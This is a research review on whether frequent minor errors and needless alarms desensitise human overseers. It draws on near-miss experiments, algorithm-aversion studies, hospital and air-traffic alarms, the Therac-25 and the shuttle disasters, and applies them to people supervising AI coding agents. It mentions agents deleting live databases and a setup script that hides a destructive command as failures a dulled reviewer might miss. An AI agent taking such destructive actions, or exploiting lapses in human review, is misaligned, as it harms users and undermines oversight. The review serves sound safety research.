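Dillon and Tinsley separately tested whether near misses lead people to take more risks themselves, since being lenient about someone else's lucky decision doesn't prove that they do. People with information about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people without it, because the risk felt lower to them. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) similarly found that people were less likely to buy flood insurance if they had information about past near misses.

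As the Bayesian model implies, taking more risk after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose an operator thinks that one command in 100 touches the wrong folder, and that half of those errors would destroy something important, so the risk per command is 0.5 per cent. The next command touches the wrong folder and destroys nothing. If the operator was sure of the error rate but had no idea how often such errors do damage, the estimated chance that an error does damage should fall from a half to a third, and the risk per command to 0.33 per cent. But if the error rate was itself a rough estimate, based on one error in 100 commands, that rate should rise to two in 101, which raises the risk per command to 0.66 per cent.

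Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of Bayesian updating and concluded that it wasn't the main explanation. People felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, the near-miss effect comes close to desensitisation in the strict sense, because caution falls further than the evidence justifies.

A coin-toss experiment supports the idea that luck alone can make people take more risks. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed five tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would guess correctly. They could take a certain 25 cents or choose a target from one to five correct guesses, with the prize doubling at each step from 50 cents to $8. Whatever happened in the first five tosses, the best target was three, which paid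 $1 on average. People who had been lucky in those tosses still made riskier bets on the next five.

Near misses can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling, with participants who had varying expertise in these hazards. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk, and those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In the empty-folder example, a developer who remembers that nothing was lost might take more risk, while one who remembers that the live data was in the next folder might take more care.

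Research is divided on whether near misses make people more cautious. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reports that some earlier research found farmers became more cautious after a near miss and some found the opposite. There is also some evidence that the extra caution fades with time. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, therefore overstates the agreement when it describes the research as unequivocal that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. Leadership may also matter. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency and when the project seemed more important.

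These experiments compare people who know about a near miss with people who don't, so they can't show how people respond as near misses become frequent. They also don't apply to errors that could not have caused a disaster, such as clumsy variable names.

### Changing ideas of what counts as a problem

People's standards can also change with the number of problems they see. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to classify stimuli and then made one category rarer. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to judge innocuous requests unethical. This happened even when the experimenters had warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it.

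This suggests that operators of AI systems may become stricter as the systems improve. A reviewer who used to accept slightly awkward code might start sending it back once the real bugs are gone. Objections would then fall more slowly than faults, so a manager who counted objections would underestimate the improvement.

The worry about frequent minor errors depends on people narrowing their idea of a problem when problems are common. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* offers some indirect support. As clear symptoms became less common, people began to count as mental illness some symptoms they had previously excluded, although the effects were small. A rise in problems wouldn't necessarily narrow the idea again, because people may find it easier to adopt a strict standard than to give one up.

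Even if the reverse does hold, it would affect some failures much more than others. If 5 per cent of outputs contained faults, a reviewer who always objected to the worst tenth of recent outputs would catch every fault and also complain about some sound work. If 30 per cent contained faults, the same reviewer would object to the worst third of the faults and accept the rest. An obvious deletion of a live database would be among the worst outputs in both cases. The reviewer would become tolerant of moderate faults, and of grave ones only if they looked moderate. A setup script that hides a destructive command might look moderate, so a relative standard could still be dangerous in AI oversight.

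Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that rarity made people less willing to call an ambiguous item a target in visual search experiments, but more willing in the dot experiments. Frequent minor errors should therefore make operators quicker to call something a fault if the search result carries over, but slower if the reverse of the concept change seen in the dot experiments does.

Feedback may determine which of the two effects appears. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people identify cancerous blood cells, cites work by Lyu and colleagues in which telling participants after each trial whether they were right could reverse the effect, at least when they did not know beforehand how common the targets were. Operators rarely get such feedback, so an experiment that provides it could produce the opposite of the effect that occurs in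 AI oversight.

### Less use after more errors

Other experiments suggest that errors make people less tolerant of a system, a reaction Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named algorithm aversion. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how people stop using fairly simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and penalise them more harshly than they would a human adviser. It also cites other research in which people favoured algorithms over human judgement.

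Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found in 2006 that people distrust an automated detector, and underestimate its reliability, when it fails on images that look easy to them. Some minor errors therefore affect trust out of proportion to the harm they do. A coding agent that misspells a file name might lose more trust than one that makes a subtle mistake in a difficult algorithm, even though the second mistake could be worse.

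Anthis and colleagues tested both ideas with an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. First, 577 adults in the United States watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. A participant's best bid was therefore the amount they expected to earn by using the tool, which was 35 cents if they thought it had a 70 per cent chance of success.

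| Failures seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Best bid if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, as algorithm aversion predicts. But bids fell by only 6 cents, when the demonstrated success rate would justify a fall of 20 cents. Participants were wary of the tool even when it had failed only once, and further failures changed their minds relatively little.

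The weak response to errors may have been sensible. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they could fail even with a good tool, and ten examples are not many. The average bids match those of a Bayesian who started out as if they had already seen nine successes in 23 attempts. Such a person would bid 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. The match doesn't show that anyone reasoned this way, and a dislike of gambling would also lower the bids. But because of the match, the weak response isn't good evidence that participants tolerated errors.

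Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, with average bids of 23 and 25 cents. However, participants who had learned exactly where the tool fails might bid less on easy diagrams and more on hard ones. These adjustments could largely cancel out in the average, because the new diagrams included two easy ones, two hard ones and four in between. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones. Also, among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones.

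Participants could only decide how much to pay for the tool and could not inspect its work, so a lower bid means less use, not more careful checking. A developer who distrusts an agent might give it fewer tasks, read its commands more closely, or do neither because of a deadline. Trust can also stay the same while performance changes. Romy Müller, an engineering psychologist in Dresden, cites a 2025 study by Huegli and colleagues in which an object detector's mistakes made people perform worse without reducing their trust in it.

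### Which mistakes people excuse

Müller's own experiments, reported in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), come closer to measuring how people judge the seriousness of an AI's mistakes. Participants saw sequences of ten images from railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone an AI had supposedly detected, though Müller had placed the highlights by hand. In each of the three experiments, 33 participants rated the AI's performance on 48 sequences, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original and highlighted images appeared side by side, so the mistakes were fairly easy to see. The results below are from the first experiment.

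| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Detected everyone | 95 |
| Missed someone hard to see | 66 |
| Missed someone in plain sight | 54 |
| Missed someone hard to see, far from the train and off the tracks | 82 |
| Missed someone hard to see, on the tracks just ahead | 36 |

Participants partly excused misses they could understand, but they still took off nearly 30 points for them. The effect of understandability is uncertain because people who are hard to see are often far away, where the train might still have time to brake. In many of the cases where the person was in plain sight, the AI had also detected them earlier and then lost them, which participants found strange in itself.

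Longer misses lowered ratings only up to three images. Sequences in which the AI missed someone in two of the ten images got an average rating of 69. When it missed someone in three or more, the average fell to about 56, with no significant difference between three images and all ten. A few bad images also counted heavily in the overall ratings. Participants rated sequences with a plain-sight miss at 54 as a whole, although their ratings of the individual images averaged 69. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people excuse occasional failures when the AI's record is mostly good.

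Danger had the largest effect, even though Müller had explained that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. Participants were mistaken to score the detector this way, but the result is encouraging for catching critical failures, because they gave great weight to consequences they could see. In the payoff experiments, by contrast, people adjusted too little to the payoffs. The visibility of the danger may explain some of the difference. A person lying in front of a train is obviously in danger, whereas a command to delete a live database can look the same as one to delete a test copy.

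The second and third experiments tested whether other mistakes change how people judge a miss. In the second, the AI sometimes highlighted an object that wasn't a person, and in the third, it sometimes made both mistakes in one sequence. Müller found no evidence that the other mistakes mattered. Yet the average rating for the same hard-to-see misses was 66 in the first experiment, 65 in the second and 72 in the third. Based on the spread of the ratings, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the second and third experiments is about 1 to 12 points. People may have been more lenient in the third experiment because the alternative was a miss and a false alarm together. This explanation is doubtful, because the first experiment included even worse mistakes and people showed no sign of leniency there.

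In the second experiment, false alarms alone lowered the AI's score by about 16 points. In the third, adding them to a miss lowered it by only 6 more. A small mistake therefore seems to matter less when it accompanies a serious one. Desensitisation is a different effect, in which a serious mistake matters less after many small ones.

Müller's published ratings might provide a first test of whether exposure to mistakes makes people more tolerant of them. Two-thirds of the sequences contained a mistake, and each participant saw the sequences in a random order. If exposure does increase tolerance, ratings of the same kind of mistake should rise between the start and end of a session. However, a rise could also mean that people were getting bored, and no group saw few mistakes for comparison.

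### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how often people saw real minor errors and then measured whether they noticed and stopped a serious one. Dillon and Tinsley measured risk-taking, Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to pay, and Müller measured ratings of mistakes that were in plain view. The Berlin experiments on monitoring after failures did measure detection, but all the failures in them mattered.

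The design described earlier, in which groups review outputs containing planted critical failures, with or without minor errors, would fill much of this gap. To test tolerance, it would also need a separate group shown minor errors that are harmless only by luck, such as the mistaken deletion of a folder that happened to be empty. Based on the near-miss experiments, this group should be more tolerant than one that sees only clumsy variable names, unless its members think of the lucky errors as disasters that almost happened.

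The second addition is a way to separate noticing from objecting. An experimenter could point out the serious fault to a random half of each group and record whether they stop the command. Everyone in that half has seen the fault, so any difference between the groups there must come from tolerance. The other half would show the combined effect of noticing and objecting. An alternative is to stop the session after the planted failure and ask what the participant had seen, as Manzey and colleagues did. But comparing only those who noticed would be misleading, because the minor errors might have affected who noticed.

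Each participant should encounter only one critical failure, because ten in a session of 300 outputs would no longer be rare, so the experiment needs many participants. Distinguishing a stopping rate of 80 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 290 people per group by the usual statistical standards. Three kinds of exposure (no minor errors, errors harmless by nature and errors harmless by luck), each split into two groups, would need about 1,750 people. This is roughly three times as many as Anthis and colleagues recruited online, so it would be expensive but feasible. Reproducing months of daily work with one agent would be much harder.

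## Measurements in hospitals, air traffic control and public warnings

Nurses and air traffic controllers work for years with equipment that sounds needless alarms all day, an exposure that a short experiment can't reproduce. Researchers have filmed them or examined their equipment's records to find out whether they respond more slowly as a result. As in the laboratory alarm experiments, nearly all the harmless events are needless alarms rather than real minor errors.

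### Hospital alarms that need no action

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it correctly described the patient's condition and led, or should have led, staff to treat the child or consult a colleague. By this definition, 87.1 per cent of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99.0 per cent on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

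Many of these alarms were correct. Heart-rate alarms in intensive care, for example, were correct 95 per cent of the time but needed action only 1 per cent of the time, presumably because the rate had crossed a limit without putting the child in danger. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, by contrast, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) had nurse scientists check 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms in adult intensive care, and about 89 per cent were false.

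### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide's group also timed nurses' responses to alarms for possible threats to life when no clinician was in the room. They measured the time until the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. The table compares these times with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until half were answered | Intensive care: minutes until 90% were answered | Ward: minutes until half were answered | Ward: minutes until 90% were answered |
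|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

Responses in both places were significantly slower after more needless alarms, as alarm fatigue predicts. But on the ward, the typical response was fastest after the most needless alarms, and only the slowest responses got slower. Just 58 alarms were in that highest-exposure group, so one or two long absences could account for much of the difference.

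Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. Slow responses could also be a cause of needless alarms rather than a result. A loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until someone fixes it, so a nurse who is held up elsewhere will return to a patient who has had many needless alarms.

The same group then ran a larger study that did adjust for such factors, covering 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, and that the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time, although other circumstances affected it greatly.

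| Circumstance | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse had only one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with a year or more |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if they had not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

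The second study is better evidence than the first, and it counts against the idea that a burst of needless alarms slows nurses' responses for the next couple of hours. The nurses apparently judged how likely each alarm was to signal an emergency. For example, an alarm matters less when a parent is at the bedside and can call for help.

Nurses may still become desensitised over a longer period, when they hear far more needless alarms than in two hours. Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones. They may have become careless or learned which alarms can wait. The study can't distinguish these explanations because nearly all of the alarms could wait.

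A real problem with a patient seems to have made nurses respond faster to that patient's later alarms, which is the closest these studies come to supporting the alertness prediction. However, a child who has needed help once is probably sicker than the others, and a good nurse would respond faster for that reason alone.

### How much slowness is justified

The second study recorded about 21 alarms per patient per hour. A nurse with three patients would get about 64 an hour and could not spend one minute on each, so some delay is unavoidable. Waiting briefly can also be a sensible way to filter out short alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit and found that 87 per cent of them lasted 30 seconds or less.

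Nurses often have information besides the alarm itself. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports that when observers on a children's ward asked why nurses had not responded to an alarm, the most common reason was a reassuring context, such as a medical team already in the room. When nurses did respond, they thought treatment was necessary in only 7 per cent of cases.

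In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found that staff in three Swedish emergency departments confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132. In the busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. They estimated that doubling that rate would add about one second to the response to a high-severity alarm and 25 seconds to a low-severity one. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if nurses are sorting alarms sensibly, but confirming an alarm doesn't prove that anyone checked the patient.

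### Questionnaires and missed emergencies

Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, surveyed 216 nurses in Saudi Arabia and measured their alarm fatigue (AF) on a scale from 0 to 52. Nurses who said that fewer than 30 per cent of their alarms were needless scored 27.6 on average, while those who put the share above 70 per cent scored 35.4. Each nurse both estimated the share of needless alarms and answered the fatigue questions, so a nurse who was fed up with alarms could have given high answers to both.

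*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies, many of which rely on nurses' own reports. In one, 93 per cent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. That is a serious complaint about working conditions, but it doesn't show how many of the silenced alarms mattered, and a nurse who silences an alarm after looking at the patient has done the job properly.

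Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, cite 98 serious alarm-related events that an American hospital accreditor recorded between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal. They attribute these events partly to desensitisation. But they also cite an analysis in which 47 per cent of incidents with heart monitors came from errors such as flat batteries, badly connected leads and poor communication. A death after an unanswered alarm therefore does not by itself show that earlier alarms had dulled anyone's response.

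A more direct method is to simulate a critical alarm on a working ward and time the response, as *Protocol for a new method to measure physiologic monitor alarm responsiveness* (Luo, McLoone and colleagues, 2020) describes. This removes the main difficulty with the video studies, because everyone agrees that the simulated alarm needs an immediate response.

*Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations* (McLoone, McNamara and Jennings, 2023) found that backup notifications and teamwork helped to get simulated alarms answered on children's wards. A ward can therefore respond well even when one nurse is slow. A developer working alone with a coding agent usually has no colleague to notice a bad command.

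### Overrides of prescribing alerts

Electronic prescribing systems are more like AI permission prompts, because they warn a doctor about an allergy, an interaction or an unsuitable dose and let the doctor change the prescription or override the warning. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reports that clinicians overrode 53 per cent of 157,483 alerts.

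Reviewers compared a sample of overrides with the patients' records to judge which were justified. An override of an allergy alert is justified, for example, if the patient has since taken the drug safely. The reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely with the type of alert. Clinicians overrode 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about kidney function, but the reviewers considered 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 per cent of the kidney ones. By these figures, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 6 per cent of all allergy alerts and 69 per cent of all kidney alerts.

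Override rates therefore have the same weakness as approval rates for AI agents. Even an unjustified override may have a cause other than desensitisation. A doctor may not know how to adjust a dose for weak kidneys, or may disagree with the guideline. To attribute unjustified overrides to earlier alerts, a study would also have to show that clinicians who had seen more needless alerts made more of these overrides.

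### Air traffic control

Controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come closer than the rules allow. The US Federal Aviation Administration asked for a study of its alerts after a mid-air collision and a near miss in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, went through recordings of 607 conflict alerts. At the centres that handle aircraft between airports, controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of alerts. The aircraft did not come too close in any of these cases.

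Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information, and warned that so many needless alerts could desensitise them. They based the warning on research in other fields. Their own data could not test it, because even in a wider sample of 1,573 conflict alerts, no aircraft lost safe distance, so controllers had no such failure to miss. They also cite 11 accident investigations in which controllers had missed an alert or failed to act properly on it. These can't show how often controllers miss alerts, because investigators choose cases where something went wrong.

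The main evidence against a cry-wolf effect in the workplace comes from Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether and when an aircraft changed course, and whether the two aircraft came too close. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or delayed responses to true ones, and no more cases in which aircraft came too close.

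*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a journal version of the study, reported 495 alerts, 45 per cent of them false, with a range of 28 to 58 per cent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered overall, but there was no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true. This is what we would expect if controllers could tell true alerts from false ones.

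The controllers' responses differed from those in the laboratory, where most of Bliss's students matched their response rate to the share of true alerts. If controllers had done the same, they would have answered about 72 per cent of true alerts at the best facility and 42 per cent at the worst. The study had only about 270 true alerts across the five facilities, but it would probably have shown a difference that large, though it could easily have missed a smaller one. No facility had a false-alert rate close to that of the children's ward, where 99 per cent of alarms were needless.

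Controllers probably avoided the cry-wolf effect because they did not depend on the alert. They watch the traffic on radar and often change an aircraft's course before the alert begins. Of the aircraft that controllers responded to in the federal study, 67 per cent got the response before the alert. An alert about a conflict that controllers are already resolving can be unnecessary without misleading them, and whether they trust it makes little difference.

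This protection seems to be weaker when conflicts are hard to visualise. Wickens and colleagues found that in those cases controllers relied more on the alerting system to warn them, yet complied less with its alerts. Operators of AI agents may often have similar difficulty seeing what is happening. A developer who has followed each step of a migration can judge a destructive command without relying on the prompt, but Grigorev had not seen the agent swap the state files, so he had little to judge the command by.

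Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, found a far higher rate of false alerts in a West African system, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Of 26 controllers they surveyed, 73 per cent reported more work because of false alerts and 38 per cent reported being less aware of the traffic. The rarity of true alerts in this system is closer to that of critical failures in a good AI agent, but two true alerts were too few to measure whether controllers had begun to miss them.

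### Tornado warnings

Most people who hear a tornado warning cannot check it against radar, and about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. They found more deaths and injuries where false alarms had been more common, after allowing for differences such as tornado strength. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

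This is the strongest field evidence for a cry-wolf effect, and it concerns deaths rather than response times or feelings. However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter, so the evidence is weakest on whether false alarms changed behaviour.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) analysed 4,162 survey responses from the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

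Distrust seems unlikely to explain the extra deaths if residents don't know how often their local warnings are false. Habituation is also an unlikely explanation, because most places get few tornado warnings. Perhaps tornadoes are harder to forecast in the same places where they are harder to survive, for reasons the statistics did not capture. The surveys have weaknesses too, because people may not act in a storm the way they report in a survey. Their results also differ, since an earlier survey found that residents misjudged the local false-alarm rate but that the actual rate still predicted how they responded.

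### Exposure that nobody assigned

Workplace studies observe people with skills and responsibilities that students in an experiment lack, in settings where a mistake can kill someone. But these studies don't randomly assign one nurse 80 needless alarms and another 20. Very sick children set off more alarms, and nurses also watch them more closely, which could hide a real loss of attention. An understaffed shift could make needless alarms seem to reduce attention when they don't, because staff would be slower both to respond and to stop needless alarms from repeating. Adjusting for these differences helps only if researchers have measured them. The effect in the first video study disappeared in the larger one that made such adjustments.

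A hospital that already planned to cut needless alarms could choose at random which wards to start with, then stage the same emergency on every ward a few months later. The roughly 40 critical events per group calculated earlier would be enough to reveal a large difference between the groups, if they were spread over enough wards for other differences between wards to even out.

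## Accident investigations and the normalisation of deviance

Disasters are rare, so workplace studies seldom include one. Accident investigators start from a disaster and work backwards through testimony, logs and memos. They can reconstruct what people learned from frequent minor faults over several years, but only in cases that ended in disaster.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electron or X-ray beams. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) count six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses.

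*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to their article, describes how the machine reported faults. After a serious fault, the operator had to reset the machine. After a lesser one, called a treatment pause, the operator could press the P key to continue, up to five times before a reset. Some messages gave only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and no documentation suggested they could mean danger to a patient. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

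An operator involved in one of the Therac-25 accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the machine's malfunctions. Most had nothing to do with patients' safety, and technicians or the hospital physicist would get the machine working again. Her training had also led her to believe that its many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. Many of the malfunctions that stopped the machine seem to have reflected real minor faults, unlike most of the hospital alarms, so the case is unusually similar to that of minor AI errors.

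The machine at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. On 21 March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter, pressed return to move through the other fields and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and classed the fault as a pause. Its display showed a dose of 6 units of radiation instead of 202, so she pressed P to proceed.

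The first beam had already burned him, and he was getting up from the table when she pressed the key. She could not see or hear this because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Simulations suggest he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

The operator's readiness to press P looks like desensitisation, but it may not have changed the outcome. Three weeks later she made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. This time the intercom worked, and she heard a loud noise and moaning and ran into the room instead of pressing P. That patient also died, so the first beam may have been enough to kill the man in March too.

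Even a very attentive operator could hardly have told from the screen whether a pause was dangerous. A sheet on the machine listed Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error, which a technician from the manufacturer later said meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed an underdose, apparently because the overdose had swamped the instruments that measured the beam. In terms of signal detection theory, the screen gave her almost no sensitivity, whatever her response criterion, so to be safe she would have had to treat every pause as a possible emergency.

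Experience contributed to the accident in another way, because the overdose occurred only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as people do after typing similar entries hundreds of times. The hospital's physicist had to practise before he could reproduce the fault, and the manufacturer could not reproduce it until he explained how fast to type.

An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but separate protective circuits stopped its beam from turning on. Ever since the University of Chicago had acquired its Therac-20, fuses had blown and breakers had tripped up to three times a week when new students were using it, then not at all for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist there, experimented with unusual editing sequences and traced the blown fuses to the software error. They were a warning of a potentially lethal fault, but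 nobody could have known that without investigating them.

The manufacturer, AECL, also gave hospitals poor information. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening of the skin after treatment. AECL wrote that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. Yet it had modified the Yakima machine that September because of an overdose in Hamilton. Leveson and Turner also report that AECL had claimed the changes made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Operators were therefore relying on a safety record that the company had made look better than it was.

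### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, that were meant to keep hot gas from escaping.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem with the booster joints back to a 1977 test, which showed that pressure opened the joints slightly instead of closing them. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not believe the movement would cause significant problems. Neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed the joints, but on the second shuttle flight, in November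 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring.

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, regards the first decision to accept such damage as the critical one, because it set a precedent. Each time the engineers found damage after that, they acknowledged it as a possible danger, analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and recommended flying again. They judged new damage against what they had already accepted, although the original design had allowed for none.

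A small allowance can add up quickly under such a rule. Suppose reviewers accept anything up to 20 per cent worse than the worst damage they have accepted so far. After ten decisions at that limit, they will accept damage about six times as bad as at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), though no single decision will have looked like a big change.

In reality, the deepest damage that NASA ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint came early, in November 1981. But damage later became much more common, and gas began to get past the primary ring. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 14 flights with eroded primary rings among the 24 before the Challenger accident. Nine of those were among the last ten flights, and only five were among the first 14.

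Vaughan explains why the engineers did not treat this as a crisis. Several flights without damage would follow a damaged one, suggesting that a repair had worked. The worst damage until then followed three exceptionally cold nights in January 1985, but the engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return and did not hurry to collect temperature data. By mid-1985, the rings were eroding on every flight. A new procedure positioned them more reliably but also made erosion more likely, so the engineers took the erosion as a sign that they understood the joint.

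The engineers also believed the backup ring would hold if the primary one failed. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that managers at Marshall accepted in December 1982 that the backup no longer worked once a booster reached 40 per cent of its maximum expected pressure. The engineers' confidence may have made sense to them, but it had less support than their formal analyses implied.

NASA managers followed every launch decision rule throughout these years, according to Vaughan. The "deviance" in the theory's name refers to the joint's departure from expected performance, not to misconduct. In July 1985, after a backup ring in another joint eroded, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. The Presidential Commission found that the booster project's manager regularly waived it. Vaughan at first took such waivers for violations, but in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA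 Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes discovering that they were part of NASA's official procedure.

The rules also made it harder to stop the final launch. The evening before, 34 people held a teleconference to discuss a forecast of around −1°C. Thiokol engineers had too little data to judge the rings below 12°C, and they advised against launching. NASA's technical culture required such advice to rest on quantitative analysis, so the missing data weakened the case for waiting. Vaughan found that all but two of the engineers thought their own side's analysis was flawed. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff.

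### Foam strikes on Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle when it re-entered the atmosphere.

The original design did not allow for foam strikes either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) finds that foam may have come off on every mission. One part of the tank had shed foam on about 10 per cent of the flights with usable images. The shuttle's heat-resistant tiles always came back damaged, so NASA had budgeted for replacing them, and foam damage came to look like another maintenance cost. Managers classed new strikes as "in-family", meaning they resembled earlier ones.

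In October 2002 a large piece of foam fell from a space shuttle's fuel tank and damaged part of a booster. Managers gave this event a lower classification than earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank, and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight. NASA had never tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

NASA still stopped launches, sometimes for months, to fix wiring problems and cracked components that could clearly destroy a shuttle. It accepted problems that had an uncertain link to disaster and had so far ended harmlessly. An AI company might similarly react quickly to a model that deletes a customer's data, but get used to one that occasionally ignores a minor instruction.

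### Organisations and individual attention

The shuttle engineers inspected the rings after each flight, measured the damage and discussed it in formal reviews, so they do not fit the usual picture of waning attention. But the official judgement of how much damage was acceptable changed. This shift differs from habituation, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A brighter warning might have helped a bored radiation therapist, but probably not the engineers, who already knew about the damage.

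An organisation can still weaken an individual's attention by deciding which faults count as minor and what operators learn about them. AECL programmed the Therac-25 to present Malfunction 54 as a pause, and the Tyler operator responded to it as one. Sedlar and colleagues describe train journeys on which drivers pass one cautionary signal after another without getting a clear one. Even conscientious drivers on such a route will probably come to treat cautionary signals as normal.

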